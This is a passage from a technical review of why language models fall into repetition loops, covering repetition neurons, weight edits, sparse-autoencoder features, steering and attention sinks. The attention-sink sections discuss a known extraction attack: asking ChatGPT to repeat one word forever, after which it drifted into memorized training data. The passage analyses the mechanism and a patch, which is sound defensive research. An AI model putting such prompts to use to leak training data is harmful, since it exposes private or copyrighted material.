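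Stolfo and colleagues found more direct evidence of a link by intervening on induction heads in GPT-2 Small. When they forced one head to attend only to the first token, the activity of the strongest entropy neuron dropped substantially. When they did the same to two more induction heads as well, it fell nearly to its first-pass level. Induction heads can therefore activate neurons during repetition, though this neuron reduces the model's confidence in the copy.

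### Permanent edits in newer models

Lazaridis and colleagues took the idea further in 2026 by changing the weights of Gemma 4 models permanently. For the three models without routed experts, they ranked neurons by an estimate of how switching each one off would change the log-probability of the loop token:

score = −Σ a · ∂ log p(loop token)/∂a

where a is the neuron's activity and the sum runs over positions in the text. A negative score means that the neuron supports the loop. The 26B model sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts, so there they looked for experts that the model used much more often during a loop.

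After choosing the edits, they tested them on new prompts and random seeds, with 96 answers per model before the edit and 96 after:

| Model | Edit | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 |

The result for E4B is the most convincing. It looped in about 15% of answers on average across five random edits of the same size, compared with 2% for the chosen edit. For the 26B model, the chosen edit did no better than random ones.

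When Lazaridis and colleagues switched off the three neurons in layer 10 of E2B that most supported the loop, loops fell from 13 to 4 in 128 answers. The four answers that still looped got stuck on various constellation names, apparently because other neurons had taken over. This may also explain why so many loops survived in Hiraoka and Inui's experiment. Reversing the sign of a single neuron, so that it worked against the loop, removed all 13. The same edit worked less well on new prompts, where it broke five loops but created three.

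Once a loop had formed, switching off that neuron at one position changed the probability of the loop word by less than 0.0001. Lazaridis and colleagues think its influence builds up over hundreds of tokens and steers the text into the loop. Hiraoka and Inui intervened only from the second copy onwards, so they could have missed neurons that matter mainly before a loop begins.

There may be no fixed set of repetition neurons. In E4B and the 31B model, neuron rankings from different loops on the same prompt had average correlations of only 0.06 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. Rankings from individual loops are noisy, and averaging over 1,000 texts should make them steadier, but the average can hide that different loops depend on different neurons. In the 31B model, the best edit combined the top neurons from loops about two television series, *Firefly* and *The Wire*. Removing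 only the neurons that ranked highly for both series left 9 to 11 loops in 64 answers, down from 13, although this set of neurons was also much smaller than the combined set.

The edits caused no statistically detectable drop on general benchmarks, but E2B's lists became less complete, and their coverage fell from 79.5% to 69.5%. Lazaridis and colleagues did not repeat Doan's pattern tests, so the edits' effect on in-context learning is unclear. In Qwen3.5-4B, an edit to 100 neurons reduced loops from 74 to 42 across 400 prompts, but 24 of the 42 were on prompts that had not caused loops before the edit.

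A broader intervention may reduce repetition better than editing individual neurons. In *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write sequences of amino acids and can get stuck on strings such as "AGAGAG". They compared the models' internal activity on repetitive and varied sequences that were equally likely to fold properly, and used the difference as a steering vector. Steering reduced repetition without making the proteins less likely to fold, and outperformed the other internal interventions they tried.

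## Sparse-autoencoder features that start and stop repetition

When Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they supported a loop, the ranking changed greatly from one loop to the next, even on the same prompt. Single neurons may be the wrong unit to study. Many are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that is active in the South Crater loop might also respond to dates, so switching it off would disturb both. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) points out that one concept may also involve many neurons. If two hundred neurons each carry a little of the information that text is repeating, switching off five may have little effect.

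A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network designed to untangle the concepts in a layer's activity. It rewrites that activity as the sum of a few directions, called features, selected from a very long list.

### From a vector to a few features

Let x be the residual stream at one position after some layer. The encoder calculates an activation for every feature:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

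ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the matrix W_enc and the two b terms are learned constants. Training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β S(f(x))

The first term penalizes an inaccurate copy, and S penalizes activity, so most features stay at zero. Some autoencoders instead set a fixed limit on the number of active features. Those that Alibaba's Qwen team released with *Qwen-Scope* (2026) keep only the 50 or 100 largest activations. For Qwen3-8B, each autoencoder describes a vector of 4,096 numbers using features from a list of about 64,000.

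At the word "Crater" in the South Crater loop, an autoencoder might describe the vector as 6 times a direction for the Moon, plus 4 times a direction for repeated text, plus some smaller terms. A researcher could then subtract the repetition and leave the Moon alone. Steering with a feature changes the vector to

x′ = x + λ dᵢ

where a positive λ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

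This works best if each feature has a single meaning, which researchers can check by inspecting the inputs that activate it most, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes. But the features depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained autoencoders on different amounts of activity from Gemma-2-2B. Only 29% of the features learned from 50 million tokens closely matched a feature learned from 500 million, although both autoencoders reconstructed the activity about equally well. A repetition feature in one autoencoder may therefore have no exact counterpart in another, so it is risky to treat it as a natural part of the model.

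### Turning up one feature at a time

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) took features from existing autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They amplified the features one at a time and checked whether the model's answers became repetitive.

To narrow the search, they first looked for layers that favour repetition. After "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack", they compared the logit of "Jack", which continues the repetition, with that of "Jackson", which does not. The contribution of layer ℓ is

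contribution = r_ℓ · (u_Jack − u_Jackson)

where r_ℓ is the layer's activity in the residual stream and each u is the direction associated with that token. They used eight prompts of this kind. One repeats "Time is always measured in seconds" and compares "measured" with "limited", which is closer to a real loop.

Yao and colleagues report that the middle and final layers contributed most. They chose layers 9 and 11 in GPT-2 Small, 22 and 24 in Gemma, and 24 and 29 in Llama, all of which are in the last quarter of the model. This is partly because their method, like Mahaut and Franzon's votes, counts only direct effects on the logits.

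Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, found signs of repetition in much earlier layers. They worked mainly with models that read both images and text, and provoked loops with adversarial inputs instead of writing the repeated text themselves. Scaling down selected parts of the residual stream in an early layer reduced loop rates by 57% on average. Repetition may therefore begin in earlier layers and become most visible in the late ones.

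Yao and colleagues then went through the features in their chosen layers, using questions that asked for lists, academic questions and everyday ones. They scored each answer by

R = Σ cᵢʷ (over words with cᵢ > 1) / Σ cᵢʷ (over all distinct words)

where cᵢ is the number of times word i occurs and w is a weight whose value they do not give. With w = 1, this is the share of the text made up of words that occur more than once. "The crater is near the pole" scores 2/6, or 0.33, because of "the" alone. A feature counted as a repetition feature if amplifying it gave a score of at least 0.4, a cutoff based on human judgements of repetitive text.

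Most of the resulting lists have 10 to 13 features per layer. The table shows scores on list questions when Yao and colleagues amplified all the repetition features they found in a layer, amplified the same number of ordinary features, or deactivated the repetition features.

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Ordinary features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features deactivated |
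|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Amplifying only the strongest 10% of features (about one feature, because the lists are so short) raised the score in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small from 0.37 to 0.55.

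### Repetition as a side effect of steering

Yao and colleagues call a feature a repetition feature when amplifying it produces repetition. This is weak evidence for the label, because strong steering of many kinds makes models repeat themselves.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered two small models towards answering in another language. Steering in the last layer consistently led to repetitive loops, although the direction was meant to control only the language. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), steering Gemma-2-2B towards fear, towards sadness or away from toxicity sharply increased repetition once the steering passed a certain strength. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used a repetition penalty in its steering experiments to reduce this problem.

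Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that a feature unrelated to repetition can easily be mistaken for a repetition feature, because amplifying it can make a model repeat itself. In Qwen3-1.7B, they amplified a feature that is normally most active when the model explains that it has no personal thoughts or emotions. Strong steering reduced the number of answers with a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence from 89 of 96 to 12. The model wrote that it pondered "the nature of self-examination and its implications", then wrote again that it was pondering. When they amplified a feature for metaphysical questions twice as strongly, 88.9% of the outputs were word loops or jumbled tokens.

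The comparison with ordinary features is therefore the most important part of Yao's evidence, but it is seriously flawed. The team defined ordinary features as those that scored below 0.4 when amplified, so their low scores in the table partly follow from the definition. The comparison does show that the repetition features' high scores were not just luck, because features that passed the cutoff by chance would have fallen back towards the unchanged score. But it can't show that the repetition features have a special connection to repetition.

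In another test, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed five sets of three features unrelated to the behaviour they were studying. Depending on the set, between 8.3% and 54.2% of outputs were broken, mostly by repeated words or characters. Comparing only the worst set with the best would produce a table much like Yao's.

The steering strength is also unclear. Yao and colleagues set it to 2 and describe the appropriate range as 1.5 to 2 times the feature's original activation, but their formula adds a fixed multiple of the feature's direction. If they multiplied the activation, a feature that was inactive on a question would have stayed at zero. Amplifying a random ordinary feature would in that case usually do nothing, because only a small fraction of features are active at any position. But at least one ordinary feature did have an effect. Amplifying a feature for political campaigns made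 the model keep mentioning "president".

Random directions would not be an adequate control either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that random changes to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B left the vocabulary of its output 90% as varied as normal, while suppressing a single feature with a change of similar size left it only 27% as varied. A fairer test would amplify other features until they disturbed the model equally, without first excluding those that cause repetition.

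### Features for names

The features that Yao and colleagues found on more than one set of questions mostly concern names, time and mathematics. Llama's include features for the names Walter and Russell, and Gemma's include one for the name Tom. Yao and colleagues conclude that names are especially likely to cause repetition. But a model pushed to write about Tom will mention Tom often, and because the score counts every mention, it could be high without any mechanism for repeating text.

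*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) lists an "induction feature" that activates on repeated patterns. Yao's search could miss such a feature because it selected features only by their effect on the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite *SAEs Are Good for Steering* for the finding that features that respond strongly to a concept rarely also have a strong effect on the model's output.

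The deactivation results are more informative because damage to a model tends to make its text more repetitive. GPT-2 Small answered one question by repeating "The Godfather", but stopped after Yao and colleagues reduced the activation of all its repetition features in layer 9 to 0.01. On academic and everyday questions, where the answers were already less repetitive, the score changed by at most 0.03.

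They did not run a corresponding test that deactivated ordinary features. Such a control matters because a disturbance can sometimes break a loop whatever its target, as when Doan and colleagues switched off random heads. In a separate comparison on list questions, deactivating the repetition features lowered the score to 0.13 in all three models, but top-k and top-p sampling reached 0.13 to 0.19 without changing any features. The advantage was clearer on academic questions, where scores were 0.10 to 0.14 with deactivation and 0.16 to 0.36 with sampling.

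### Features from spontaneous loops

The Qwen team searched in the other direction in *Qwen-Scope*. They collected answers in which a model had fallen into endless repetition by itself, then measured how much each feature's activation rose between the first and last occurrence of the same repeated token:

Δᵢ = fᵢ(last occurrence) − fᵢ(first occurrence)

In the South Crater loop, this would compare "Crater" in the first copy with "Crater" in the last. A feature for craters should be about equally active both times, so it should be filtered out. This comparison is tighter than the 30-token windows Hiraoka and Inui used to find repetition neurons, because the token stays the same. But like their score, it could also pick out features that respond only to the model's confidence.

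The team plotted the activation of one of the features they found in Qwen3-8B. In an answer that became repetitive, the activation rose sharply around the start of the repetition and stayed high for the rest of the answer. It stayed near zero in a normal answer, and a randomly chosen feature stayed near zero in both.

They then steered the model with the repetition features at several layers. Amplifying the features made normal answers repetitive, and suppressing them made repetition less common on examples prone to it. These tests are stronger evidence than Yao's because the team had chosen the features by when they were active, not by the effect of amplifying them, so the steering could have failed.

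The suppression result is hard to explain as a side effect of steering. The amplification result is less secure, because the team describes no test with unrelated features in this experiment. They did run one in their study of features that make a model switch languages unexpectedly, where removing an unrelated language feature had a negligible effect.

*A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar control for repetition in models that refine a whole passage instead of writing it token by token, so their loops may have other causes. Steering against a repetition direction made the text less repetitive, but steering with random directions or directions calculated from shuffled labels did not reliably do so. Repetition returned when the steering became too strong.

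These results don't show whether the Qwen features are involved before the first repeat. Amplifying them can start a loop in an otherwise normal answer, but they may not do so in ordinary use. Their activation rises around the onset of repetition, which would also happen if something else started the loop and the features then kept it going.

### The same features in useful repetition

The Qwen team found that endless repetition and useful repetition involve the same features, though it had expected different ones. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-8B whether it is true that "People use time to buy money" and told it to repeat the entire request before answering. The repetition features were highly active as the model copied the request. They were also active when it copied the answer options of a history question in order to discuss them.

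These features therefore seem to represent repetition in general, whether it is a mistake or a correct quotation. That makes sense if they are connected to copying, since the model has to do much the same thing in both cases until the copy should end. The mechanism that stops the model after one copy of the question is probably somewhere else.

Permanently suppressing repetition features is risky because a model with weaker ones might loop less but also misquote a question or change a variable name in a program. The team had added a term to the training loss to reduce unexpected language switching. The term penalizes a language feature when it rises above its usual level in text that should not contain that language. They decided against doing the same for repetition because it might harm normal copying.

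They did not measure that harm, and the evidence for it is limited. The two published examples show that the features are active during useful repetition, but don't show that the model needs them for it. A direct test would be to suppress the features while a model restates questions or copies code, and count the errors. Yao and colleagues checked that Llama could still answer questions about Rome and the Vatican after they deactivated related features, but that tests knowledge rather than exact copying.

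It might be safer to suppress the features only after a program detects a loop. LoopGuard similarly deletes stored copies of the repeated text only after detecting a loop. The program could not rely on the features' activation alone, because it would also be high during a long quotation. It would have to check the output too, for example by counting how many copies the model has already written.

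### Teaching a model with steered loops

The Qwen team instead used the features to produce bad examples for training. They had first tried to steer models towards better answers, but this could not make a model solve problems that need several exact steps, and it sometimes made the text less fluent. These limitations don't matter much for training examples that are meant to be bad.

The team used DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. This normally provides little training against rare failures. If 1% of a model's answers loop, a group of eight has only a 7.7% chance of containing a loop. The team therefore amplified the repetition features while generating one answer in every group, and generated the others normally.

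The method was tested on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, using about 10,000 prompts held out from training. In all three models, the share of answers with endless repetition dropped sharply early in training and ended very low. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly.

Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on the models' other abilities. It raised scores on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages, by 2.3 to 5.8 percentage points, but lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 0.7 to 2.1 points. None of the benchmarks isolates exact copying, so it remains unclear whether the training impaired useful repetition.

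The experiment shows that training on looping examples helps, but not that a sparse autoencoder is needed to make them. The team compared its method with training that had no added loops, not with training on loops from another source. Greedy decoding or prompts that already contain repeated text could supply such examples more easily. Xu and colleagues had already used artificially repeated sentences to reduce loops in a much smaller model, although their training method was different.

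This approach may also leave the repetition features in place. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Rewriting or Reweighting?*, 2026) tracked how the internal activity associated with repetition changed during further training in models from four families. Training on example answers altered the structure of this activity substantially, while training with rewards mostly kept the structure and changed how the model used it. If the same is true of the Qwen models, they learned to enter repetitive states less often without losing the ability to repeat. Measuring the features before and after training, in loops and in requested quotations, would test this.

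## Attention sinks and the failure to repeat one token many times

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that when ChatGPT was asked to repeat one word forever, it repeated the word for a while and then drifted into unrelated text, some of it memorized training data. If every copy of a text makes the next copy more likely, the request should instead have produced a very stable loop.

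The clearest measurements come from a related OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. For single-token words, the probability of another copy dropped from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 copies, but for words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand. An explanation of this repeated-token divergence therefore has to account for both the drop and why one extra token in the word prevents it.

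During training, several documents share one sequence, separated by a special token, and the model learns to ignore everything before that token. Nasr and colleagues guessed that a long run of one word might have a similar effect. They tested this on LLaMA-7B, which also diverges but did not output training data. As the copies of the word accumulated, their query vectors in the last layer quickly approached that of the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), which marks the start of a text. The query vectors of tokens in ordinary generated text did not. Later work connects this to the unusual way transformers treat the first token.

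### Where spare attention goes

Attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its spare attention somewhere. In most models, much of it goes to the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for such a token.

One way to run a model on endless text is to store keys and values only for the most recent tokens. With only the last 1,024 tokens stored, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book, so its predictions were almost useless. Storing the first four tokens and the last 1,020 instead lowered perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

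The damage comes from the softmax function. Suppose the first token has a score of 8 and 1,000 other tokens have a score of 0. The first token gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 1,000), or 75% of the attention, and the others share 25%. If the program deletes the first token, the others share 100%, and the head adds four times as much of their content to the residual stream.

This probably explains why the speech model Moshi became repetitive much less often when it kept the first entry in its memory. But an intact sink does not prevent loops in general. In the LoopGuard experiments, keeping the first few tokens did not stop the loops.

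Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first token becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined the first token's key and value vectors in Llama-3-8B. The key vector points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so the token gets a high attention score, but its value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens. A head that attends to it therefore adds very little to the residual stream.

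### What sinks are for

The most common explanation for attention sinks is that they let a head do nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) reports heads in Llama and OLMo models that are active on some kinds of input and act as sinks on others.

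Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a sink is unavoidable for one simple task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model attended to ordinary tokens at the other positions, it could output zero only by shrinking their values to almost nothing, which would prevent it from producing the average at the trigger. It therefore has to put nearly all its attention on BOS until the trigger arrives. When Ran-Milo replaced softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, the sink disappeared and the model still solved the task.

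Barbero and colleagues think sinks also stop tokens' information from mixing too much across many layers. On this view, larger models should have more sinks, and in the Llama 3.1 family they do. The share of heads that gave BOS more than 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model, and 78% in the 405-billion model. Small models trained on contexts of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks.

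In their more direct test, they changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change affected the other tokens' vectors much more when BOS was missing. This result is harder to interpret because removing BOS can damage a model in other ways. In one of their own small models, trained with BOS always in first position, removing BOS raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

*Attention Sinks* (2025) instead proposes that sinks tag groups of tokens with information that later layers use, such as whether a statement is true. The two accounts could apply to different sinks, since *Attention Sinks* also covers punctuation.

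A model can do without attention sinks if its heads have another way to add nothing. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave the heads a gate that depended on the current token. This removed most of the sinks with little effect on perplexity. Adding a dedicated sink seems to be less effective. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but others kept using the first token as a sink.

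### How a model recognizes its first token

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that a long run of one token triggers the mechanism that normally creates the attention sink. They worked out most of the details in LLaMA-2 7B.

LLaMA-2 does not give its tokens position numbers. It uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys so that the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The model therefore has to work out in some other way which token is first. Yona and colleagues describe three steps:

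1. In the first attention layer, a token's query is nearly at right angles to its own key, so the token attends mostly to other tokens. The first token cannot see any others and has to attend to itself. Its output therefore contains only its own value, while later tokens' outputs include information from the tokens before them. This difference marks the first token, and a single neuron in the same layer's feed-forward block can separate the two groups perfectly.
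2. In the next layer, a few neurons respond to the mark and add very large numbers to the first token's vector. The researchers call them sink neurons.
3. Later layers attend heavily to the token with the enlarged vector, which makes it a sink.

A long run of one token interferes with the first step. Nearly all the tokens that the thousandth copy of "crater" can attend to are also "crater". Their value vectors in the first layer are identical, so averaging them gives the same vector. The output is therefore almost the same as if the token had attended only to itself, as a first token does, and the sink neurons respond as they would to a first token. In LLaMA-2's middle layers, the copies received about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence.

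Other experiments support the idea that a token becomes a sink when it keeps only its own information in the early layers. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. In all five models tested, doing this only in the early layers produced 90% to 93% of the effect of doing it in every layer. Doing it only in the middle or late layers did not create a sink.

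Sun and colleagues found that at least 98% of vocabulary items acquire an enlarged vector when they come first, in all seven Llama and Qwen models they tested. The feed-forward block responsible amplifies one particular direction, s, and its output in the affected channels is approximately

output ≈ λ (s · h)²

where h is the token's rescaled vector and λ is a large constant. Doubling the match with s quadruples the output. A run of copies may therefore have little effect at first and a large one once their vectors are close enough to the trigger direction.

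Enlarged vectors appear to be only one way to create a sink, though current Llama models do seem to use them. When Sun and colleagues replaced their model's normalization step with a different function, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while the share of sinks rose from 46% to 61%. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), however, describes sinks as a consequence of the enlargement and not of softmax.

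### How many copies it takes

Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in four models and reported how many copies it took to create a false sink:

| Model | Copies needed | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1, 7B | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 4,000 | 2 |

These numbers help reconcile the finding with an experiment described earlier, in which Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models mostly wrote too many copies when asked for up to 512. For Llama 3 at least, 512 copies are far too few to create a false sink. The researchers used no more than 32 copies in the other single-word tests.

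To check that the neurons enlarge the vectors, Yona and colleagues set the neurons to zero while LLaMA-2 read 1,200 copies of each of several tokens. The vectors for both BOS and the copies became much smaller, and the other three models gave similar results. The selection method partly guaranteed this result, because the team counted a neuron as a sink neuron only if switching it off had this effect on repeated tokens. However, they had picked the candidates by how much they contributed to BOS's vector, so the ablation still supports the claim that BOS and the copies depend on the same neurons. The team measured the size of the vectors in this test, not whether the model went on repeating.

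### How the prompt loses its weight

In practice, a run of copies usually follows BOS and an instruction. These earlier tokens should tell the first layer that the copies are not at the start, but their share of the attention shrinks as the run grows. Suppose there are k earlier tokens, each with a score s, and n copies with a score of 0. The share that goes to the earlier tokens is

share = k·eˢ / (k·eˢ + n)

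Take k = 5 and s = 4, so that each earlier token has a clear advantage over each copy:

| Copies | Attention on the earlier tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.965 |
| 100 | 0.732 |
| 1,000 | 0.214 |
| 4,000 | 0.064 |

These invented numbers illustrate why the effect can take hundreds of copies to appear, and how sensitive that count is to the scores. The earlier tokens' share falls to half when n = k·eˢ, which is 273 copies here and 2,017 if s rises from 4 to 6. The ninefold range among the four models could therefore come from a difference of only about 2.2 in these scores.

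Yona and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Take a fixed prefix of k tokens followed by n copies of a token x. As n grows, the last copy's vector converges to the vector that the model would compute for x alone, with no prefix and no BOS. For a single attention layer, they show that the distance between the two is at most

2·r·k·e^δ / n

where r is the length of the longest value vector and δ is a constant that limits how far apart the attention scores can be. The total weight on the prefix is at most k·e^δ/n, and everything else the last copy attends to has the same value as x.

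They extend the result to many layers by induction, but their proof skips a step. It treats the last copy's vector in one layer as if it depended only on that copy's vector in the layer below, although attention also brings in all the earlier positions. The result still holds under their assumptions because the early positions, whose vectors have not yet converged, get a smaller and smaller share of the attention as the run grows. These positions slow convergence slightly, to a rate of about (log n)/n instead of 1/n.

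The theorem describes the limit, and the constant can be very large. If a sink's score is 10 points above the others, e^δ is at least 22,000, so the prefix could keep its influence in that layer for tens of thousands of copies. In Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues saw no strong sinks in the two lowest layers, where tokens mostly attended to recent ones, so the prefix can fade there much sooner. Yona and colleagues compared the first attention layer's output for a lone token with its output for up to 500 copies after BOS and a short prefix. The difference shrank clearly within that range.

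Convergence may also explain why Nasr and colleagues saw the copies' queries approach that of BOS. The theorem predicts that a copy will come to resemble the same word at the start of a text, not BOS. But Sun and colleagues found that tokens with enlarged vectors become nearly identical after normalization, whatever word they represent. A lone "crater" and BOS may therefore have almost the same normalized vectors through much of the network.

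### Why a model loses count

A year before Yona's paper, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *Transformers need glasses!*. They compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. If information about position fades with distance, the final vectors of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, which they call representational collapse. Computers store vectors with limited precision, so at some length the two vectors become identical and the model has to predict the same next token for both sequences.

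Researchers asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a string and compared its final vectors for strings that differed by a single 1. At about 50 digits, the difference was close to the limit of numerical precision. With varied digits, the vectors converged only in longer strings. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

Collapse can make a model miss information as well as miscount. The same team gave Gemini 1.5 a string of ones that ended in a zero and asked for the last digit. By 300 digits, the model had begun to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first and it was asked for the first digit.

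Yona's theorem implies the same for long runs, because if 1,000 copies and 1,001 copies both produce nearly the same vector as a single token, those two vectors must also be close to each other. This may contribute to the over-repetition in the counting tasks described earlier, although *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found no unusual attention pattern behind counting failures in five small models.

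Representational collapse alone does not explain the drift into other text, because a model that cannot distinguish 1,000 copies from 1,001 could still write "crater" forever. Yona's theorem also shows that the vectors of the copies converge to the vector of a single "crater" at the start of a text. A document that begins with "crater" is unlikely to repeat the word immediately, so the model should write something else, with little influence from the instruction to repeat.

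### If every position had a number

If a model added a different vector to each token for its position before the first layer, the thousandth "crater" would differ from the first before any attention took place. Averaging over the copies would no longer give the vector of a lone first token, so a long run should not create false sinks as easily.

GPT-2 works this way. Gu and colleagues gave four models 64 tokens of ordinary text, of random tokens, or of one token repeated, with no BOS in front. The table shows the percentage of heads in which the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average:

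| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

The last three models use rotary embeddings. Gu and colleagues prove that, without a prefix, every copy of the token has exactly the same vector in every layer of such a model, even in a short run. All the copies get enlarged vectors, and the attention that would normally go to the first token spreads across them. The runs in Yona's experiments follow a prefix, so they approach the same state gradually as the prefix loses its influence.

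GPT2-XL kept its sink because the sink depends on the first position vector. When Gu and colleagues swapped that vector with the one for position 5, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 62.28% to 1.44%, and 57.63% of heads had a sink at position 5.

They did not test whether GPT2-XL can go on repeating a word for longer. The comparison also raises a problem for applying Yona's account to ChatGPT, because Gu and colleagues list GPT-3 among the models with learned position vectors. If GPT-3.5 kept that design, the copies of the repeated word would not be identical at the start, and Yona's theorem would not apply to it directly. The sharp fall after about 250 copies, which prompted much of this research, might then have a partly different cause.

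### Patching the sink neuron

If false sinks cause the drift, preventing them should let the model keep repeating. Yona and colleagues wrote a small patch that records a sink neuron's activity at the second token of the input, where it normally has an ordinary value. The patch then uses that value at every later position, in both the input and the generated text. The first token remains a sink, but no other token can become one through that neuron.

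They compared three of the four models with and without the patch on standard benchmarks. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Benchmark | LLaMA-1 | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible. That seems fair for LLaMA-2, but Mistral did slightly worse on all five tests, and LLaMA-1 lost almost two points on TruthfulQA. Sun and colleagues also found enlarged vectors at full stops and line breaks, and the patch would presumably remove those too. These benchmarks use fairly short texts, so they might not reveal a problem with long documents.

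There is less evidence that the patch stops the drift. Yona and colleagues report that it does, but they give only two LLaMA-1 examples and no rate of divergence before and after the patch. It would also help to know whether patching another very active neuron has any effect.

Even with a perfect patch, the prompt would still lose its share of the attention as the copies accumulate, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they have not removed this weakness. A filter that blocks repeated words would be less reliable than the patch, because they found that some combinations of different tokens activate the same neurons.

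### What the account leaves open

Some common words did not create sinks in LLaMA-2 at any number of repetitions the team tried. These words may keep attending to the prefix for longer, and so need more copies than the team used. That is more likely than the words being exceptions, because the convergence theorem applies to every token, and Sun and colleagues found that 99.65% of LLaMA-2's vocabulary gets an enlarged vector in first position. Measuring the prefix's share of first-layer attention for each word could test this explanation.

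The explanation of how the first layer marks the first token is specific to LLaMA-2. The other three models also have sink neurons and enlarged vectors for repeated tokens, but their first attention layers behave differently. The self-attention experiment in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* suggests that something similar happens in the early layers of other models.

Nobody has explained why some of the drifting text is memorized. A return to the start of a document would explain why the text is unrelated to the prompt, but a model can begin a new document without copying an old one. Nasr and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have seen the same training text many times, which makes memorization more likely. Yona and colleagues also looked for leaked text in Pythia-12B, whose training data is public. After 50 copies of a word, the model wrote a passage about 3D printing that paraphrased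 one in the data, which is weak evidence of memorization. They say the connection between sinks and leakage remains unclear.

### Why longer loops survive

The account does explain why words of two or three tokens are so much more stable. Suppose a word consists of tokens A and B, and B attends equally to every token in a long run of the word. Half of its attention goes to A and half to B, so the result is

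½ v_A + ½ v_B

however long the run becomes. A lone B would give v_B. The two never converge, so the first layer has no reason to mistake B for a first token. The commas in the Gemma experiment probably help in the same way. The South Crater sentence has 14 different positions in its cycle, so it should be even harder to confuse with a lone token. This is a simplified calculation, but it agrees with the 99% probability that Nasr and colleagues measured for longer words.

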